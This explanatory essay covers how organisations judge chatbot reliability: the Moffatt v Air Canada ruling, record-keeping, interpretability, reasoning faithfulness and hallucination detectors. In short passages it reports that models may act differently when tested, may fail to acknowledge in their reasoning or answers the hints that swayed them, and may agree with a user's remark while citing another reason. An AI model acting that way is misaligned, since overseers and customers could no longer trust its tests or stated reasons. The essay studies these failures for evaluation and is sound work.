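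The ruling has limited authority. Business Law Today points out that it isn't a court decision, but considers the ruling a useful reminder that companies remain liable for their AI tools. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot* (2024) describes it as a small step from earlier law, which dealt with tools that follow pre-programmed rules. Air Canada didn't explain how its chatbot worked, so it may not have been generative AI. The tribunal's reasoning doesn't depend on this, because the tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the website. The airline had also weakened its case by relying on contract terms that it didn't submit.

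Cases against the provider of a general chatbot raise different questions, because the provider isn't describing its own prices or policies. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a radio host had been accused of embezzlement. A court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI in 2025. The journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong and soon established that the accusation was false, whereas Moffatt believed the chatbot and lost money.

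A warning may therefore protect a provider whose users know that they are consulting a fallible general tool, but it may do much less to protect a company whose chatbot explains the company's own rules. Two decisions from different countries and areas of law are too few to establish a firm rule. Families have since brought wrongful death suits alleging that chatbots lacked adequate safeguards.

### Cost, secrecy and records that go out of date

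Small organisations have reason to worry about the cost of keeping records, and the Omnibus cited the burden of complying with the original Act to justify several changes. But most of the expense is in testing and monitoring, and writing down the results adds little. If an employee who costs $30 an hour spends five hours a month on the record, the expense is $150 a month. Preventing one loss the size of Moffatt's award every five months would cover that. A café whose chatbot only gives opening hours could reasonably keep a record of just a few lines.

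A record can also be used against the company that keeps it. If the shop wrote in September that the chatbot gets sale items wrong and did nothing, a customer who lost money in December could argue that the shop knew about the problem. This gives companies a reason to avoid looking for faults. But Air Canada lost its case without any such record, and a shop that documents a fault and then deals with it can more easily argue that it took care.

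Providers have stronger grounds for secrecy than deployers do. Details of training data or computing power could help competitors, and publishing all the questions in a test could spoil it, because later models might learn the answers. Those reasons don't justify withholding an error rate on a stated task, a list of common failures or the date of a model change, which reveal little about how to build the model. If attackers might exploit a weakness, providers can tell deployers about it in confidence. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business, although IBM sells mainly to other companies, which may demand more information than ordinary users do.

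Records age quickly, so they should be dated, but they are still worth keeping. Even when an update makes the error rate obsolete, the list of known failures is a good starting point for testing the new version. The shop can rerun its fixed questions and update most of the record in a day, provided that it knows the model has changed. Advance notice of changes is one of the easiest things for a provider to pass on, and it reveals almost nothing about how the model works. Without it, a deployer may keep relying on an outdated record.

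## How does judging reliability differ from explaining how a model works?

Suppose a customer asks the refund chatbot about boots from a sale, and it replies that the shop will refund them within 30 days, although the shop doesn't refund sale boots. The chatbot's record shows that it gets about one in ten questions about sale items wrong, so the mistake is no surprise, but the record doesn't explain why it happened. For an explanation, staff could ask the chatbot for its reasons or turn to interpretability, research that explains a model's outputs by what happens inside it.

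### One wrong answer, three kinds of evidence

| Evidence | What it could tell the shop about the boots | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A record of performance | How often the chatbot makes mistakes like this one | What caused this mistake |
| The chatbot's stated reasons | Which rule it claims to have applied | Whether that rule influenced the answer |
| Findings about the model's internal workings | Which internal activity accompanies or causes such mistakes | How often customers get a wrong answer |

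Testing can help find the cause of an error. Putting the correct policy page into the prompt by hand, for example, can reveal a fault in retrieval without anyone looking inside the model.

Staff can easily ask the chatbot to explain its answer. It might write that every item has a 30-day return period, which would prompt staff to check whether it had received the rule on sale items. But this explanation, like others that chatbots write, may not describe how the model reached its answer.

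Interpretability researchers study the model's calculations. At each layer, every token has a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Researchers look for patterns in these numbers, or change them and see how the output changes. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that found patterns corresponding to whether a model knows a person or thing, and these patterns affect whether it tries to answer or declines. A finding like this could help explain why a model invents facts about an obscure person. The shop would find it hard to apply to the boots, especially if its provider doesn't give customers access to hidden states.

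### Why rewording shifts an answer

Faghih and colleagues measured prompt sensitivity without needing to know why rewording a question changed the answers.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, try to explain the changes. They treat the model as a mathematical function that turns a prompt's hidden state, *h*, into the logarithm of the probability of a particular next token, *y*. If two prompts with the same meaning have hidden states *h*₀ and *h*₁, then approximately:

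|log *P*(*y* | *h*₁) − log *P*(*y* | *h*₀)| ≤ ‖gradient at *h*₀‖ × ‖*h*₁ − *h*₀‖

The gradient measures how steeply the log probability changes with the hidden state, and the last term is the distance between the two hidden states. Similarly, two people on an even slope can differ in elevation by at most the slope's steepness times the distance between them.

Liu and Chu trained an image classifier that grouped pictures of the same kind of object. A language model could similarly keep its answers stable by bringing prompts with the same meaning close together, but the language models moved them further apart. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost zero in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The gradient shrank, but not enough to stop the upper limit from rising.

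A high limit allows a large shift in probability but doesn't guarantee one, so Liu and Chu also intervened directly by copying the hidden state from one wording into the model's calculation for another and letting the model continue. In Qwen1.5-4B, the average difference in log probability between two wordings was 2.49 without this change and 0.73 when they made it three-quarters of the way through the model. The typical gap in probability therefore fell from a factor of about 12 to a factor of two. Some reduction was likely because the remaining layers received more similar inputs, but the result supports the idea that distance between hidden states contributes to prompt sensitivity.

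The largest of the 11 models had only 4 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and the analysis covers one token at a time. The formula is also an approximation that works best when the hidden states are close together, but in the study they moved apart.

The shop can't use this theory to calculate how often rewording a question will make its chatbot answer wrongly, but it can use the theory to get ideas for tests. In most of Liu and Chu's comparisons, spelling mistakes moved hidden states further than paraphrases did. The shop could therefore add misspelled questions to its test set and count the errors to find out whether misspellings make its own chatbot less accurate.

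### Can a good record be enough?

Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, because experience showed that it worked. The philosopher Alex John London used examples like this in 2019 to argue that accuracy can matter more than explanation when doctors use AI.

Juan Durán and his colleagues have developed a more general theory called computational reliabilism. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) holds that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it, meaning one whose outputs are true most of the time. *Grounds for trust* (2019) compares such an algorithm to a reliable espresso machine. Someone who got a good cup today can expect another tomorrow, as long as they still have the same machine. This condition matters for the refund chatbot, because a provider that updates the model has in effect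 replaced the machine.

Reliability gives people reasons to act on an output, but further evidence can defeat those reasons. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) calls them "defeasible reasons". A customer may reasonably believe the chatbot's answer about the boots until they see "no refunds" on the receipt.

Durán doesn't think a good record is enough by itself. In 2025 he wrote that he favours a version of his theory based on propensity, meaning how often a system would be right over a suitable range of cases. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) had described the theory as "frequentist", which would make reliability depend on how often a system has been right. On Durán's view, the shop's eight errors in 400 questions are evidence of reliability but do not define it.

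Durán illustrates the limits of a good score with a system that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to classify people as criminals or non-criminals from about 1,850 identity photos. Its AUC was 0.954, which means that a randomly chosen photo from the criminal group had a 95.4% chance of ranking above one from the other group. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. Durán treats the figure as 95% accuracy, which isn't quite the same, but his argument doesn't depend on the difference. Criminality depends on laws and social circumstances, so neither a good score on these photos nor knowing which facial features the system used would justify believing that someone is a criminal because of their face.

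Durán therefore looks for three kinds of evidence of reliability. The first is technical performance, including accuracy and validation. The second is the proper use of scientific and expert knowledge, which Wu and Zhang's system lacked. The third is how well a system stands up to debate, testing and replication by others.

### When a record may not be enough

A system's record may not apply under new conditions. Durán gives the example of Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. He describes it as successful in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to local doctors' best diagnosis. Agreement with doctors is an imperfect measure of whether an output is right, but a hospital in Seoul couldn't rely on the American results alone. Durán accepts that a system may be reliable only locally.

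Organisations can state the conditions of a test and repeat it when those conditions change. This works only if someone notices the change and recognises that it matters, which an explanation of how the model works can help with. If a shop knows that its chatbot confuses sale items with ordinary ones, it can anticipate problems with a new third category, such as outlet stock, before any customer asks about it.

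Another objection is that a model may behave differently when someone is testing it. It could respond to features of test questions that ordinary ones lack, such as unusually tidy wording. The shop's weekly sample of live replies reduces this risk, but no sample can show what a model will do in a situation that hasn't come up yet. In principle, interpretability could reveal the cause of a harmful behaviour before the behaviour appears, although researchers would still need evidence that they had identified the right cause.

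Organisations may also owe reasons to the people their decisions affect. An employer that uses AI to reject a job applicant can't answer the applicant's complaint by pointing out that the system is right 95% of the time. The applicant may want to know whether the system misread their qualifications, or what they could do differently next time. Computational reliabilism is a theory of when to believe an output, so it doesn't settle what an organisation owes the people it makes decisions about.

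This objection is fairly easy to answer for the refund chatbot. The customer needs to know the rule on sale items and that the boots were in the sale, and staff can explain both without knowing anything about the model. It is harder to answer for the employer if the rejection wasn't based on a written rule. In that case, a person could make the decision using stated criteria and treat the AI's output as only one piece of evidence. Asking the system to write a reason afterwards wouldn't be enough unless the employer could show that the reason had affected the decision.

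### Do explanations help people decide when to rely on AI?

Doctors may also need more than an overall accuracy rate when they disagree with a system about a particular patient. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) attributes to Durán and Jongsma the proposal that the doctor should follow whichever judgement is more reliable, their own or the system's. It concludes that computational reliabilism is currently "insufficient" to resolve such disagreements.

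Suppose a doctor and a system each choose between two treatments for 100 patients:

| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 75 | 5 |
| Doctor wrong | 15 | 5 |

The system is right for 90 patients and the doctor for 80. They disagree on 20 patients, where the system is right about 15 and the doctor about five. Always deferring to the system is therefore better than always overruling it, but a doctor who could recognise those five cases and overrule the system only then would be right for 95 patients.

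Q. Vera Liao, in *Facilitating Appropriate Reliance on AI*, a 2025 talk, presents a simple model of this decision. A right choice brings a reward *R*, and a wrong one a loss *L*. If the person thinks the AI has a probability *P*<sub>m</sub> of being right and gives themselves a probability *P*<sub>h</sub>, the expected benefit of relying on the AI instead of themselves is:

[*P*<sub>m</sub>*R* − (1 − *P*<sub>m</sub>)*L*] − [*P*<sub>h</sub>*R* − (1 − *P*<sub>h</sub>)*L*] = (*P*<sub>m</sub> − *P*<sub>h</sub>)(*R* + *L*)

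The person should therefore rely on the AI whenever its probability of being right (*P*<sub>m</sub>) is greater than their own (*P*<sub>h</sub>), however much is at stake. In the 20 disagreements, the doctor should start by assuming a 75% chance that the system is right and a 25% chance that they are. An explanation would help if it led the doctor to judge themselves more likely to be right in the five cases where they are, while still judging the system more likely to be right in the other 15.

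Older research suggests that explanations often fail to help people judge reliability. Much of this research was on feature-based explanations, which show how parts of the input affected a prediction. For example, Durán describes a tool called LIME that can show that sneezing and a headache counted towards a diagnosis of flu, while the absence of fatigue counted against it. Liao reports that such explanations didn't improve appropriate reliance and could increase overreliance. People may lack the motivation or ability to find signs of error in the explanations, and may see them as justifying the prediction.

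Kim and colleagues found that ChatGPT's explanations could be persuasive even when its answers were wrong, so a convincing explanation doesn't show that an answer is reliable. Most of the research Liao reviews predates language models and covers systems that sort cases into categories. The findings concern people deciding whether to accept an output, so they don't rule out that the same explanations could help a developer find a fault.

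### What written reasoning can leave out

The reasoning a model writes before its answer is faithful if it reflects what led to that answer. Researchers can test this by adding a hint to a question and seeing whether the model's answer changes. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) first recorded a model's ordinary answer to a multiple-choice question, then asked the question again after a sentence saying that a Stanford professor favoured another option, chosen at random. If the model switched to that option, the hint had probably influenced it, and the researchers could examine its written reasoning.

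In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that reasoning models do not always acknowledge in their reasoning that such hints influenced them. *Lie to Me* (2026) extends this work by comparing the reasoning with the final answer. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, acknowledged the hint in 93% of its reasoning texts but in none of its answers. For DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the figures were 97.8% and 5.3%. These were among the three most extreme models, but they show how much people can miss if they read only the answer. Across all the model families tested, reasoning was less faithful when the hint applied social pressure than when it involved breaking rules.

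*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that a model's reasoning can be faithful even if it doesn't mention a hint that influenced the answer. For example, a hint might lead a model to look for arguments for option B, which might then lead it to choose B. The reasoning would be incomplete, but it would still have helped cause the answer. The paper also points out that a model may mention a hint that had no effect. Its experiments used three small models, so the results may not apply to larger reasoning models.

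The chatbot's explanation of its answer can leave out something important to the shop. If the customer wrote that sale boots are surely refundable, the chatbot might agree because of that remark but give only the 30-day rule as its reason. Staff can check for this without relying on the explanation by comparing the chatbot's answers with and without the remark.

### Detecting likely errors from hidden states

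Interpretability researchers have also built detectors that check a model's hidden states for signs of hallucination. They collect many answers, label them right or wrong, and train a program called a probe to distinguish the two groups by their hidden states. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) finds that simple probes are usually enough, because the average hidden states of the two groups differ in a consistent direction.

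Most probes use the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer, so they can't be used when the model's provider keeps those states private. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) avoids this problem by giving the question, the retrieved documents and the finished answer to a second model, the observer, which doesn't write anything. The detector averages the observer's hidden states from a middle layer over the answer's tokens and converts the result into a probability that the documents don't support part of the answer.

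The researchers trained the probe on 15,090 answers labelled by people and tested it on another 2,700, of which 35% contained unsupported material. Its AUC was between 0.879 and 0.894 with four observers. When the researchers asked the same observers whether the answers contained anything unsupported, the AUC was between 0.418 and 0.728. The hidden states therefore contained useful information that the observers' replies didn't convey. Reading an answer took between 0.06 and 0.2 seconds on average, so a company could check answers before sending them.

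The probe was much less useful when errors were rare. For the two models that gave unsupported answers about 10% of the time, its F1 score was about 0.40. F1 combines the share of unsupported answers a detector catches with the share of its flags that are correct. For example, a detector that caught 60% of unsupported answers but was right in 30% of its flags would score 0.40.

The probe also checks whether documents support an answer, not whether the answer is true. If the shop's chatbot retrieved an old policy that allowed refunds on sale boots, the probe could correctly find that the document supports the answer, even though the answer is out of date. Because the observer is a different model, its hidden states can't show how the chatbot arrived at its reply.

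Obeso and colleagues built a different detector, which reads a model's hidden states as it writes and flags invented names, dates and citations. On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, its AUC was 0.90, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning. The detector caught about 70% of invented details while wrongly flagging 10% of genuine ones. They don't consider this good enough for real products, and they warn that the method isn't designed to catch errors that wrongly connect real things. The answer about the boots is an error of this kind, because the boots and the 30-day rule both exist but the rule doesn't apply to them.

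Suppose the shop finds a detector with the same rates for whole replies. In a month with 20,000 replies, 2% of them wrong, it would give these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply is wrong | 280 | 120 | 400 |
| Reply is right | 1,960 | 17,640 | 19,600 |
| Total | 2,240 | 17,760 | 20,000 |

If the shop automatically blocked every flagged reply, it would block seven correct replies for each incorrect one. The detector would be more useful for choosing which replies staff should read. They would find 280 errors among the flagged replies, compared with about 45 if they read the same number of replies chosen at random.

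### Why a detector needs its own test

A detector can have a high AUC and still perform poorly on rare errors. In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) trained detectors to find the exact token where a hallucination begins. One had an AUC of 0.895 on a test in which 2.4% of tokens were the start of an error. In use, it found only 23% of these tokens, and 46% of its flags were wrong.

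Some published scores are also misleading because of how researchers built the tests. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) examined six sets of test questions and found that four put both a correct and a false answer in the prompt. On one of these sets, a program that only compared the texts, with no access to hidden states, had an AUC of 0.98. One of Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own detectors scored 0.96 on that set, but only 0.62 when models wrote the answers freely.

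Studies can also get conflicting results on the same dataset. Hussain and Kantarcioglu report that all 22 of their methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, the dataset that Rathmayr and colleagues used, although their table also includes scores of 0.39 and 0.78. Rathmayr and colleagues got much better results, perhaps partly because they had more data, since Hussain and Kantarcioglu used only 500 of the answers. An organisation therefore can't assume that one study's score will apply to a detector it builds or configures differently.

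Detectors may also fail on new subjects. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested detectors based on small groups of neurons, the basic units of the model's calculations. In five small models, the average AUC was 0.783 when the training and test questions came from the same field and 0.563 when they came from different fields, such as law and science. *HACK* (2025), however, found that changing the style of prompt changed its probes' results by less than 5%. Detectors may work better with new prompt styles than with new subjects, though the two studies used different methods.

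The labels used to train and test a detector can also be wrong. Obeso and colleagues had Claude search the web and label the details in each answer, and a human reviewer agreed with 84% of the 50 labels they checked. When the researchers planted errors in accurate texts, this process caught 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the unchanged details. A detector trained on such labels can learn some of their mistakes, and a test that uses the same kind of labels may not reveal this.

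The shop would have to check a detector's flags against the shop's refund policy. Staff could mark random samples of 400 flagged and 400 unflagged replies. With the rates in the table above, they would expect to find about 50 errors in the first sample and three in the second. From those three, they would estimate that the detector misses about 130 errors a month, but the 95% interval would run from about 45 to 390, so they would need to mark many more unflagged replies for a precise estimate.
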